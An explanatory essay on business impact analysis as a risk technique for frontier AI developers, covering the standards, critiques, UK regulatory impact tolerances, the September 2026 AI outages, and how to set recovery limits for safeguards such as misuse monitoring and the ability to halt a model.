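# Business impact analysis as a risk assessment technique for AI companies

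## How business impact analysis works

Business impact analysis (BIA) is a method for working out how losing a function would harm an organization over time, and how soon the organization would need that function back. A bank might apply it to payments, or a hospital to patient records. According to David Window in *Throwing the BIA Baby Out with Bathwater?* (2025), from the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions, BIA began in information technology as a way to decide which systems to attend to first. International standards now cover it, including IEC 31010:2019, a catalogue of about forty risk assessment techniques that Standards Malaysia's *Risk Management* (2021) reproduces in full. The catalogue does not recommend techniques for particular circumstances. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed such techniques in 2023 for companies trying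 to build artificial general intelligence, and they considered BIA but rejected it.

### Risk assessment, continuity and frontier AI

IEC 31010 divides risk assessment into three steps, which it takes from ISO 31000, the general international standard on managing risk. An organization first identifies its risks by finding out what could happen. It then analyses what might cause each event, how likely the event is and how bad the consequences would be. Finally, it evaluates the risks by comparing them with one another and with its own objectives and limits to decide which ones call for action. A shipping company, for example, might identify engine-room fire as a risk, estimate how often fires break out and what they cost, and then judge whether the risk justifies a new sprinkler system.

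ISO 22301, *Security and resilience* (2019), defines business continuity as an organization's ability to continue delivering products and services during a disruption, within acceptable time frames and at a predefined capacity. A disruption is an incident, foreseen or unforeseen, that causes an unplanned shortfall in the expected delivery of those products and services. ISO's committee draft of the third edition, also titled *Security and resilience*, will replace the 2019 text. Comments on the draft closed on 10 May 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Security and resilience* page.

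Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Koessler and Schuett use the term "AGI company" for a company that aims to build artificial general intelligence. These companies sell access to their models, so they have ordinary business functions that can be disrupted. They also have safeguard functions, which are the work they do to prevent harm by their models, such as monitoring for misuse, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and responding to incidents. Much of the worry about frontier developers concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of widespread and significant harm such as millions of deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order.

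### The steps of the method

ISO 22301 defines BIA as the "process of analysing the impact over time of a disruption on the organization". The analysis produces a statement of the organization's continuity requirements and the reasons for them. Clause B.5.4 of IEC 31010 is slightly broader and includes the capabilities an organization would need to manage the disruption and recover to an agreed level of operation. Analysts collect information through questionnaires, interviews, workshops or a combination of these.

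An organization has to decide which types of harm count before it can estimate them. The BIA requirements in ISO 22301 (ISO, 2019, clause 8.2.2) therefore begin with impact types and the criteria for judging them. Financial impact is the obvious type, and IEC 31010 adds legal, environmental and operational impacts. Even a large impact will be missing from the results if nobody listed it at the start.

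The analysis itself starts with a list of products and services. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), a companion specification also known as ISO/TS 22317, assigns this step to top management, who put the products and services in order of priority. Companies with hundreds of them usually group them into a more manageable number. The analysts then trace each product back to the activities that deliver it, and from those activities to the people, equipment, data, premises and suppliers they depend on. A manufacturer may analyse whole processes before single activities, an intermediate step that BCI's *Good Practice Guidelines 7.0* (2023) treat as optional. The work multiplies quickly, as in Window's hypothetical organization with two products, six processes and fifty activities.

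The analysts then estimate how the harm from losing each activity grows as an outage lengthens, which is the distinctive part of the method. A single figure for the cost of an outage would hide this pattern, because harm rarely grows at a constant rate. An hour without payroll may do no harm on the 10th of the month but a great deal on the last day, and a penalty clause can sharply raise the cost of an outage within a minute.

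The organization uses these estimates to set two time limits. The maximum tolerable period of disruption is the time after which the impact of not resuming an activity becomes unacceptable. The recovery time objective is the target time for resuming the activity at a specified minimum capacity, which may be well below normal service. It must be shorter than the maximum tolerable period to leave some margin in case the recovery goes badly. For data, the organization also sets a recovery point objective, which is how much recent work it can accept losing.

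ISO 22301 refers to impacts that would become unacceptable "to the organization", so the analysis takes the organization's viewpoint. Financial regulators in the United Kingdom use a related limit called the impact tolerance, the most disruption to an important service that a firm may tolerate. They judge it partly by harm to customers and markets. A company following ISO 22301 may also count harm to outsiders, since the standard lists the protection of life, property and the environment among the benefits of continuity management, but the company sets the threshold itself.

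In the last steps, the analysts map dependencies and rank the activities. Activities depend on suppliers and on one another, so one that earns no revenue may have to be restored before one that earns a lot. The ranking shows which activities should get staff and equipment first during a disruption. The analysts consolidate the results, and top management approves them. ISO/TS 22317 recommends repeating the process periodically, such as every year, and whenever the organization or its surroundings change significantly. For a company whose products change every few months, the second condition would apply almost continuously.

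### An invented example

Suppose a company serves an AI model to paying customers over the internet. All the figures here are made up. While the service is down, the company loses $1 million an hour in revenue. Once an outage passes 4 hours, it contractually owes customers $10 million in credits. After 24 hours, customers begin to leave for competitors, which costs a further $5 million an hour. Management has decided it could not accept losing more than $50 million in one outage.

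| Length of outage | Lost revenue | Contract credits | Departing customers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $4 million | none yet | none yet | $4 million |
| 12 hours | $12 million | $10 million | none yet | $22 million |
| 24 hours | $24 million | $10 million | none yet | $34 million |
| 26 hours 40 minutes | $26.7 million | $10 million | $13.3 million | $50 million |
| 48 hours | $48 million | $10 million | $120 million | $178 million |

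After 24 hours the company has lost $34 million, which leaves $16 million before it reaches its $50 million limit. It is now losing $6 million an hour, so it will reach the limit in another 2 hours and 40 minutes. The maximum tolerable period of disruption is therefore about 26 hours 40 minutes. For any t above 24, the loss in millions of dollars after t hours is t + 10 + 5(t − 24), which equals 50 when t is 26⅔. Doubling the limit to $100 million would extend the period only to 35 hours, because the company would still be losing $6 million an hour.

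The company sets a recovery time objective of 12 hours. An outage of that length would cost $22 million and leave a margin of more than 14 hours if anything went wrong. Management might well ask for a target of under 4 hours, which would avoid the credits. Choosing that target depends on what faster recovery would cost. Under ISO 22301, the organization addresses this in the next stage, when it chooses its continuity strategies and considers their costs and benefits.

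The next step is to account for dependencies. The serving system cannot restart until the company's login system is working, and the restart then takes 4 hours. To meet the 12-hour target for serving, login must be back within 8 hours. Suppose the login team had looked only at its own work, found that an outage there caused no direct loss of revenue, and set itself a target of 24 hours. Serving would then return at hour 28, 16 hours behind its target and after a loss of $58 million. The company would have broken its own limit even though the login team had met its target. Login therefore comes before serving in the order of recovery, even though serving is what customers pay for.

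### Consequences without likelihood

IEC 31010 classifies BIA as a technique for analysing consequences and controls (the measures an organization already has for modifying a risk). It applies to the organization as a whole, covers the short to medium term, and informs tactical decisions, which fall between strategic and operational ones. Its results can be numerical or descriptive. The standard rates the need for starting data and the effort as medium, and the required expertise as low, meaning that the technique is intuitive or takes one or two days of training.

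The same standard grades techniques against the steps of risk assessment. BIA is "strongly applicable" to analysing consequences and "applicable" to identifying risks, but "not applicable" to analysing likelihood, determining the overall level of risk or evaluating risk. Fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of faults that could produce it, is by contrast strongly applicable to likelihood and not applicable to consequences.

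In the invented example, none of the arithmetic depended on how often the service fails. The maximum tolerable period is 26 hours 40 minutes whether outages happen every month or once in a century, because BIA assumes that a disruption has happened and counts from there. If a 12-hour outage had a one-in-ten chance of happening in a year, the expected annual loss would be $2.2 million, but at one in a thousand it would be $22,000. A company deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know which probability is closer to the truth, and it has to estimate that by some other method.

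ISO 22301 leaves likelihood to a separate risk assessment, in which the organization identifies what could disrupt its prioritized activities, analyses and evaluates those risks, and decides which ones to treat. The organization may do the business impact analysis and the risk assessment in either order. The BCI guidelines also separate the two. This separation makes some sense, because a company that has planned for the loss of its login system is better prepared whether the cause is a fire, an intruder, a bad software update or something nobody anticipated. However, leaving likelihood out of the business impact analysis is harder to justify when the subject is catastrophic risk.

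### Guesses and wish lists

Most of the weaknesses that IEC 31010 lists for BIA are human ones. BIA relies on the knowledge and beliefs of the people who fill in the questionnaires or attend the workshops, and they may have too simple or too optimistic a view of what recovery will require. Group dynamics in a workshop can also distort the analysis of a critical process, and the analysts may struggle to learn enough about what the organization does. ISO/TS 22317 adds that it is common for some participants to overstate their requirements and for others to understate theirs.

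How much this matters depends on which number is wrong. If customers of the company above started to leave after 12 hours instead of 24, the maximum tolerable period would drop from 26 hours 40 minutes to 16 hours 40 minutes, and the margin between it and the 12-hour target would shrink by more than two thirds. Before its first long outage, the company would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures, but the calculation would look equally exact with either.

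Window, who defends and teaches BIA, writes in the same BCI article that "hardly anyone" carries out the whole task in strict accordance with good practice. The first BIA he worked on, more than twenty years ago, consisted of a huge questionnaire that came with consultants' software. The result was largely a wish list of resources, with "arbitrary guesses" for the recovery time objective and the maximum tolerable period, terms that few respondents understood. Senior managers rarely take part, he writes, so he does the analysis for them and submits it as a report, which they will then take the time to contradict.

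### The case for dropping it

Some practitioners think the method cannot be fixed. David Lindstedt and Mark Armour wrote a manifesto and a book on what they call Adaptive Business Continuity, and one of the manifesto's ten principles is to omit both risk assessments and business impact analyses. ASIS International's *Book Review* (2018) reports their argument that such studies go out of date quickly and are useless for continuity planning.

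Armour goes further than some of his supporters. In *(Re)introducing Adaptive Business Continuity*, published in Disaster Recovery Journal, he calls defining priorities for resuming services a wasted effort. He argues that teams can restore many activities in parallel and that priorities change when a disaster arrives. His example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when lockdowns changed demand so drastically that they upset the priorities organizations had already set. He would have an organization measure its capability to recover, improve it, and measure it again. This cycle is simpler than the traditional one, though he says it requires considerably more skill from the practitioner.

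In *Technical Review*, Alberto Mattia quotes other arguments from the manifesto to rebut them. One is that the time an organization can cope without a service depends on too many factors to identify or quantify, so the realistic answer to how soon the service must return is "It depends." Another is that executives know their organization well enough to name its critical services without a study. The manifesto also cites Rainer Hübert's 2012 paper, *Why the Business Impact Analysis Does Not Work*, which warns of costly and even fatal misinterpretations.

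Mattia, who runs a continuity consultancy, replies that a competent analyst never asks a manager how soon a service must return, because the question invites a subjective answer. Instead, the analyst assumes the worst case, estimates the impacts and derives the time limit from them. Mattia says executives already help select the critical services, but in a large organization they cannot work out the recovery sequence without the people lower down who know how things fit together. He thinks poor practice does not make the method worthless. He declines to comment on Hübert in detail, noting only that the paper came out well before ISO/TS 22317.

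That last reply would be stronger if practice had since improved. ISO published the first edition of ISO/TS 22317 in 2015, but ten years later Window was still describing a procedure that almost nobody follows properly. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the low expertise rating in IEC 31010, because if BIA gives sound results only when experienced people do it, one or two days of training will not be enough. The institute has responded by simplifying BIA, and its 2023 guidelines cut the number of BIA types to three. BCI's *Never Bring Me a Problem, Always a Solution* advises spending less time on colour codes and subjective labels and more on the adverse impacts themselves, with people rather than AI tools deciding what is unacceptable.

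The critics' evidence is no stronger. In *Estimated value realisation*, Lindstedt calculated that the adaptive approach may deliver value 18 to 20 times faster in some phases of the work. He based the calculation on estimates and concedes a potentially wide margin of error, and delivering value faster does not necessarily mean recovering well from a disruption. The reviewer for ASIS International objected that Lindstedt and Armour concentrate on resuming operations and neglect an event's effects on reputation and intellectual property. A BIA would record those effects if they were on its list of impact types.

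Armour's pandemic example exposes a real weakness that remains even if analysts assume the worst case. A worst-case estimate can shorten the time limit for a service, but it cannot reveal that customers will suddenly want a different service. This weakness mostly affects rankings and financial estimates. It affects the map of dependencies much less, because in the invented company, serving cannot restart until login is back, whatever customers want.

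## Why a 2023 review for AGI companies rejected it

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) examines which established techniques could help AI companies assess catastrophic risks. Koessler and Schuett, who did the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, thought it would be a mistake to ignore what other industries already knew. But they expected companies to also need methods made for AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

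### How they chose

The 2023 review started from the catalogue in IEC 31010:2019 and then searched four industries with a long tradition of risk assessment: finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. It drew on textbooks, guidelines from international agencies and consultations with risk management experts. The search found more than 100 techniques, although IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones.

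The 2023 review used four criteria to shorten its list of techniques. A technique had to apply to risks to society and not just to a business, because a catastrophe would affect everyone. It also had to account for very unlikely but very harmful events. The review excluded techniques for making sure people perform routine tasks reliably, since AGI companies in 2023 seemed to have no routine tasks where an employee's mistake could lead to catastrophe. It also excluded many techniques for assessing hardware reliability, on the assumption that hardware failures matter much less for catastrophic risks from AI.

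Koessler and Schuett expected some of these decisions to go out of date. For example, they thought companies should reconsider the techniques for human reliability if employees began overseeing a dangerous AI system. They gave no condition for reconsidering the requirement that a technique apply to society, which BIA failed. Of the remaining techniques, they favoured those that can handle complex interactions between events, combine different people's views and clarify future developments, and selected ten.

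### The entry in the appendix

The review lists BIA in an appendix of techniques it did not select. Its three-sentence description presents BIA as a way to use surveys, interviews or workshops to identify critical business processes and functions, so that an organization can plan for disruptive events. The description leaves out the estimate of how harm grows over time and the time limits that follow from it. The review also lists BIA as a technique for identifying risks, whereas IEC 31010 classifies it under consequences and controls. This difference has no bearing on why the review rejected BIA, but someone who knew the method only from this entry would not learn what it is mostly for.

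The review rejected BIA because it is "limited to financial risks" and leaves out risks to the organization's environment "for their own sake". The environment here means everyone and everything outside the organization, not only nature. The review excluded two measures from finance for the same reason. Value at risk estimates how much a set of financial assets could lose over a given period under normal market conditions, and the review also faulted it for neglecting unlikely events. Conditional value at risk concentrates on the worst losses, so the review excluded it only because it is limited to financial risks.

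The review's other criteria would probably not have ruled BIA out. It is not a technique for human or hardware reliability, and because it sets likelihood aside, it does not neglect rare events. The rejection therefore rests on whose losses BIA counts.

The review argues that a technique for assessing catastrophic risks must apply to society as a whole, because that is where those risks fall. It rejects BIA on the grounds that BIA covers only financial risks, and covers harm to other people only when that harm costs the organization something. The requirement about society is reasonable, but the description of BIA needs checking.

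### Is BIA only about money?

The claim that BIA is "limited to financial risks" is too strong as worded. The phrase exactly describes value at risk, which is a sum of money, but BIA mainly produces lengths of time and an order of recovery. The catalogue from which Koessler and Schuett started also lists environmental and other non-financial impacts, and under ISO 22301 a hospital could count deaths.

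Correcting the wording does not answer the objection, however, because a company can list environmental impact and still measure it only by what the damage costs the company. An oil company might record a spill as a fine, a clean-up bill and bad publicity, and leave out the losses of local fishermen who never sue. The words "for their own sake" cover this case, and most of the objection depends on them.

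ISO 22301 supports this objection, because the standard defines the analysis by the impact of a disruption "on the organization". Suppose one customer of the invented AI company in the previous section runs an ambulance dispatch service on the model. After 3 hours without the model, callers start to wait dangerously long. The company loses that customer's fees during the outage and may owe it a contract credit, but the table of losses already includes both. The analysis does not count the danger to callers, so the maximum tolerable period of disruption stays at 26 hours 40 minutes, by which time callers have been in danger for 23 hours 40 minutes.

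The company could fix this by adding danger to the public to its impact types and setting a limit for it. Koessler and Schuett accept similar changes to techniques they selected. They suggest that a company using a risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by likelihood and consequence, could add "global" as the highest category of consequence. They also recommend checklists, among which they include privacy and environmental impact assessments. They say they adapt existing techniques only slightly, and adding one impact type looks like a slight adaptation.

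The purpose of an environmental impact assessment is to find harm to others, while a BIA will find such harm only if the company chooses to look for it. Whether BIA applies to society therefore depends on whether the criterion is about what a technique could cover or what companies normally use it for.

### NIST's wider version

*Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of BIA for cybersecurity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It notes that organizations have traditionally used BIA for lost availability, when a system or its data cannot be used. The NIST version also covers lost confidentiality, when someone discloses information without permission, and lost integrity, when someone alters it. A criminal who encrypts a company's files and threatens to publish them attacks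 both availability and confidentiality, so a study of downtime alone would miss part of the damage. NIST first published the document in 2022, and the 2025 update made only editorial changes.

In this version, executives identify the functions that the organization's mission depends on and the assets that support them, and decide how much risk they will accept. The owner of each system then works out the worst-case effects of losing its availability, confidentiality or integrity, including partial losses, in which the system keeps running but performs badly. The owner records the results in a BIA register, which risk managers use to rank cybersecurity risks. As in an ordinary BIA, likelihood is assessed later, in a separate analysis.

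This would help an AI company somewhat, because a thief can copy model weights without causing any downtime. But Quinn and colleagues still measure impact mainly by the organization's mission, finances and reputation. They include citizens under reputation, as people whose good opinion benefits the organization. For the theft of intellectual property behind a new product, the document lists long-term losses in future revenue, share prices, reputation and competitive advantage. A company that applied the same list to stolen model weights would leave out anything the thieves did with the model.

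The document does allow organizations to consider harm to other people to some extent. A footnote describes the impact types as illustrative and tells organizations to define their own. The document also cites a federal scale that rates harm to individuals as well as organizations, and quotes a definition of critical suppliers that mentions life safety. The word "mission" may allow the broadest reading. A public agency exists to serve citizens, so harm to citizens can count as harm to its mission. An AI company whose mission included public safety could reason the same way, but NIST's method would not require it to. Quinn and colleagues observe that in commerce, long-term goals and the next quarter's earnings call often determine mission priorities.

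### Impact tolerances in UK finance

UK financial regulators did not leave this choice entirely to companies. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and the integrity of markets. In its policy on operational resilience, the PRA says one reason for the rules is that firms "may not necessarily consider the public interest" when deciding how much to invest. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper by the regulators, describes requirements for firms to consider effects "beyond their own commercial interests".

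The rules took effect on 31 March 2022. A firm must identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance for each one, and make sure it can stay within that tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption. According to the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish the required mapping and testing.

Under the FCA's rules, the tolerance is the point at which further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the financial system or the orderly operation of markets. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* lists factors for a firm to consider, such as how many clients a disruption would affect, how vulnerable they are and how much money they could lose. The firm's own financial loss also counts, but only "where this could harm the firm's clients" or endanger the financial system or markets. A BIA usually does the reverse,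 counting harm to clients because it costs the firm money.

The FCA's *Building operational resilience* describes intolerable harm as harm from which consumers cannot easily recover, which is much more severe than inconvenience. In one example, a firm that provides electronic wallets sets a tolerance of 2 hours because some of the customers who rely on its wallets to pay bills would have no other way to reach their money. In another, a motor insurer allows 2 days for its claims service. A third firm, which manages investments, cannot find a single tolerance for generating orders and refers instead to an existing £30 million threshold for paying out on trade errors. Even one of the regulator's own examples therefore uses a cost to the firm rather than a measure of harm to consumers.

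The PRA's version is closer to an ordinary BIA. Under the PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements*, a bank sets its tolerance at the first point where disruption would threaten its safety and soundness. A bank in a category of systemically important institutions must also consider the stability of the UK financial system. The PRA tells firms to judge safety and soundness by looking at their profit and loss, their reputation and the chance of legal or regulatory censure. Insurers must also consider the protection of policyholders. A firm that answers to both regulators may therefore have two tolerances for the same service.

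Some respondents to the FCA's consultation asked how impact tolerances differ from BIA, but the chapter on impact tolerances in the FCA's reply does not compare them directly. The two have much in common. Both lead to a time limit, and the PRA tells firms to disregard the cause and probability of a disruption when they set a tolerance. But a tolerance applies only to services that people outside the firm use, so payroll cannot have one. A firm must still map any internal work that an important service depends on. It must also test whether it can stay within the tolerance, and the FCA expects it to report any failure.

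A company can set a tolerance and still use the rest of a BIA. The PRA treats recovery time objectives as requirements that a firm can set to stay within its tolerance. An AI company could likewise keep its dependency map and recovery targets, and change only the harm that determines the outer limit. Copying the FCA's wording about harm to a firm's clients would not be enough, because the ambulance callers are clients of the dispatch service, not the AI company. If the company counted harm to anyone, its limit for serving the model would fall from 26 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours or less.

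Its 12-hour recovery target would then be far too long, and even a 4-hour restart would be too slow. The company would need a standby system or a fallback agreed with the dispatch service. The FCA's *Operational resilience* recommends such mitigating actions when a firm cannot recover a service in time.

The objection that BIA neglects other people therefore describes ordinary practice accurately, but it does not show that the method has to work that way. The UK rules still assume that a disruption has occurred, but they set limits based on harm to outsiders. Regulators also thought that firms might not consider the public interest unless required to, which supports Koessler and Schuett's concern.

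The UK rules also allow for cases in which restoring a service would make things worse. According to the FCA, a firm that spreads a computer virus by resuming a service has not stayed within its tolerance. An AI company would need the same exception if its model were the source of the danger.

### Financial trouble and safety work

Even a BIA that measured only financial impact might be somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge in their conclusion that catastrophic risks are intertwined with the other risks AGI companies face, since companies expecting financial difficulties, for example, "may be tempted to reduce their safety efforts". They add that fully understanding catastrophic risk may require considering every type of risk relevant to these companies. They also suggest that a company could put financial and reputational risks on the same risk matrix as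 catastrophic ones. A BIA could supply some of the consequence estimates for the financial and reputational risks.

This gives BIA a small, indirect role. It could estimate what a long outage would cost the invented company. Whether the company then cut its safety work would depend on its cash reserves, investors and managers, which the analysis doesn't cover. A company might also get into financial trouble without an outage, because it failed to raise money or a competitor released a better model. Koessler and Schuett offer the temptation to cut safety work as an illustration and give no evidence of how often companies yield to it.

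A BIA could even add to the temptation. Managers looking for savings would have a list of activities ranked by how soon the company would suffer without them. Safety research might well be near the bottom, because the company could stop it for months before losing any revenue.

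## What the analysis could show a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer could use BIA on the services it sells to find out how soon customers need a model back after an outage. It could also use BIA on its safeguard functions to find out, for example, how long it can go without monitoring for misuse before people outside the company are in danger.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) described outages as common but the failure of all three at once as unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* both draw on the companies' status records, which give roughly these times.

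| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Length | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | 2 hours 50 minutes | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | about 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 3 hours 37 minutes | Outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | 2 hours 12 minutes | Routing error |

The Claude outage affected the website, the coding and office tools, and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. OpenAI listed fifteen components of ChatGPT and four of Codex, its coding tool, as affected. It applied a fix at 8:17 a.m., but error rates later rose again. Outside monitors also recorded about half an hour of failures at Google's Gemini, although Google posted no incident.

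Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, which would fit a shared cause, but Anthropic had not said whether the two outages were connected, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI blamed a routing error.

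The outages did show that organizations treat these models as part of their infrastructure. Duke University's IT office gave its users progress reports on both Claude and services that rely on OpenAI's models (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that businesses should have fallback procedures and continuity plans for AI. Neither source quantifies customers' losses.

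Tauschek, of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, tells customers to do a BIA and set recovery targets for their uses of AI. Some work can wait in a queue, some can go to a smaller model, and some must go back to people. He also warns that paying for a second provider helps only if the two providers fail independently. A UK bank whose important business services rely on a model would already have to include it in the mapping that regulators require.

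### What a developer could learn about its own service

The developer would first estimate the harm from an outage of a given length. An outage as long as Grok's would have cost the invented company described earlier about $3.6 million, with no contract credits. It would also have lasted more than half an hour past the point when the ambulance callers were in danger. Real revenues can be larger. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is about $5.3 million an hour, but Anthropic would probably lose less than this rate in a three-hour outage, because monthly subscribers would keep paying.

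Overlapping outages complicate these estimates. If the invented company's competitors were also down, its customers would have no better alternative. If only the competitors failed, the company might receive a surge of new requests. Tauschek warns that automatic retries and switching between providers can overload the services still running. A developer might therefore need more than its normal capacity to restart safely, even though a recovery time objective can allow for less.

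Short outages are more disruptive when they affect AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. As Tauschek points out, one failed request may interrupt several minutes of work and leave changes half finished. The developer could set a recovery point objective for this work, such as losing no more than the last five minutes, and have agents save their progress often enough to meet it.

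The map of dependencies may be more useful than the estimates of loss. OpenAI reported that, in another outage, an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service supporting authentication, causing two periods of errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. The login system had the same place in the invented company's order of recovery. A BIA would not have stopped the faulty update, and OpenAI may already have known how much depended on that service, but a company that did not know could have used a BIA to find out before the outage.

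A BIA would also map suppliers. In its October 2026 S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing capacity. These companies also compete with Anthropic and could put their own needs first. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software to distribute work among different chips and cloud providers, which reduces its reliance on any one of them. A BIA would examine how much of Claude's traffic could move to other suppliers within an hour of losing one, and what would happen if that software failed.

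Two suppliers may also share a weakness. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, several services at Cloudflare, a separate internet infrastructure company, also failed because they used storage that depended on Google Cloud. Estimates of recovery time can also be misleading. Amazon's storage service took more than four hours to recover in February 2017, partly because engineers had not fully restarted some of its large systems for years. Tauschek uses both cases to argue for tracing the whole chain of dependencies and testing recovery plans.

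### Whether developers already do this

Public documents show that OpenAI and Anthropic have controls for keeping their services secure and available, but they do not establish whether either company performs a BIA. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period. The latest report covers availability from July 2025 to June 2026. Only authenticated users can access it, and the portal page does not mention BIA.

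OpenAI also commits in its *security measures* to ensuring that it can restore systems after an interruption. Its *supplier security measures* require suppliers to have a response plan for incidents that affect availability. Neither provision specifies how OpenAI decides what to restore first.

Anthropic lists SOC 2 reports, an information security certificate under ISO 27001 and an AI management certificate under ISO 42001. Neither company lists ISO 22301. A company can follow that standard without obtaining a certificate, so the omission is only weak evidence that either company doesn't follow it.

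The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 also leave the question open. They list losing access to computing capacity as a possibility, but don't estimate how the effects of that loss would grow. Tauschek's advice is for companies that buy AI services, so it isn't evidence of what developers do.

### Safeguards as functions that can be lost

A developer could apply the same method to its safeguard functions, though Koessler and Schuett did not propose this and it is not an established use of BIA.

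An ordinary BIA could easily miss these functions, because a model can answer requests without anyone checking them for misuse. Customers who would immediately notice a broken login system might never notice a broken monitor. The developer would have to add each safeguard to the list deliberately and count harm to outsiders as a type of impact.

Anthropic already has a reason to count harm to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. It must also consider its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under NIST's version of BIA, Anthropic could therefore treat harm to the public as damage to its mission.

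The harm from losing a safeguard would grow differently in each case. The table gives plausible worst cases rather than measurements.

| Safeguard | Lost for an hour | Lost for a day | Lost for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | Some dangerous requests go unchecked | Attackers notice and send more | An attacker completes a long project, such as new malware |
| Protection of model weights | An intruder already inside copies the weights | Other intruders find a way in | Thieves have copied the weights and are running the model |
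| Incident response | An attack already under way continues | The attack spreads to other systems | Several incidents build up without anyone containing them |
| Ability to halt a model | A model already causing harm continues | The harm reaches many more people or systems | The company has to rely on suppliers to cut off computing power |

Monitoring depends on computing capacity, records of requests, software that flags suspicious requests and staff who review them. If monitoring fails but the records survive, the company can check them later and close accounts, although it cannot take back answers the model has already given. If the service is designed to block every request when monitoring fails, no use goes unchecked, but customers lose access to the service.

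Restoring the protection around model weights does not undo a theft, because the thief keeps the copy. The time limit for restoring it therefore depends on how quickly someone could copy the weights. Suppose they occupy 2 terabytes. An intruder could copy them in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but would need about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. A cap on outgoing traffic could give the company much longer to repair its other protections, if the cap still worked when they failed. Protection also depends on suppliers, since Anthropic rents capacity from several companies and plans to use data centres that outside partners will manage.

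Losing incident response may do no harm on a quiet day, so analysts would have to assess the effect of losing it during an attack. The team needs staff, communications and access to the systems it is investigating. According to Tauschek, a faulty maintenance command in October 2021 cut off Meta's services and disabled internal tools, which slowed recovery. An AI developer could have a similar problem if its responders needed the company's own model to read logs or write fixes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its safety research.

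To halt a model, the company needs an authorized person to be available and a working connection to every place where the model runs. If the company sent the order through the same software that distributes the model's work, one fault could disable both the distribution of work and the ability to halt. A separate way to stop the model would avoid this. Because stopping the service is the obvious fallback when monitoring fails, the company might restore the ability to halt before it restores monitoring.

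### How long monitoring could be down

Suppose the invented company's service handles 5 million requests an hour, and one in a million is a serious misuse attempt that monitoring would stop. Without monitoring, the company would expect 5 unscreened attempts an hour. If management tolerates at most 10 in one disruption, monitoring can be down for at most 2 hours.

An analysis that counted only financial losses would rank monitoring last, because losing it costs no revenue. If the analysis also counted harm outside the company, monitoring would rank ahead of serving, which had a limit of 3 hours even with the ambulance callers included. Adding lawsuits to the financial estimate would narrow the difference between the two analyses, but only by the amount the company expected to pay. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI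 incident.

Suppose the repair takes 10 hours. The company could run without monitoring for the first 2 hours, but would then have to stop the service for 8. On the earlier loss figures, this would cost $8 million in revenue and $10 million in contract credits, or $18 million in total. A 6-hour repair would stop the service for only 4 hours, which would cost $4 million and avoid the credits. Management could compare the $14 million saving with the cost of a standby monitor.

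But stopping the service for 8 hours would endanger the ambulance callers. The company could avoid this by serving fewer customers. A limit of 10 expected attempts allows 10 million unscreened requests, which the company could use in 2 hours or spread over 10. If it served one fifth of its normal traffic throughout the repair, it would still lose $8 million in revenue, but the dispatch service could keep running. Its contracts would determine whether it owed the credits. It could also serve only customers it knows well, who would probably misuse the model less often.

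### What the example assumes

The 2-hour limit is based on an average. If attempts arrive independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of more than 10 attempts in 2 hours is about 42 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the company would have to stop the service after about 1 hour 14 minutes.

The rate might not stay steady either. If attackers learned that monitoring was down and sent ten times as many dangerous requests, the company would expect to reach its limit in 12 minutes. The one-in-a-million figure is also uncertain, because it comes from the attempts that monitoring has caught. On the other hand, an unscreened attempt can still fail, since the model itself may refuse the request.

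The calculation also assumes that the company notices the failure immediately and can stop the service on time. If nobody notices for 3 hours, the company will have passed its limit before the repair begins. To reduce this risk, the company could test the monitor every few minutes with a harmless request that it should flag.

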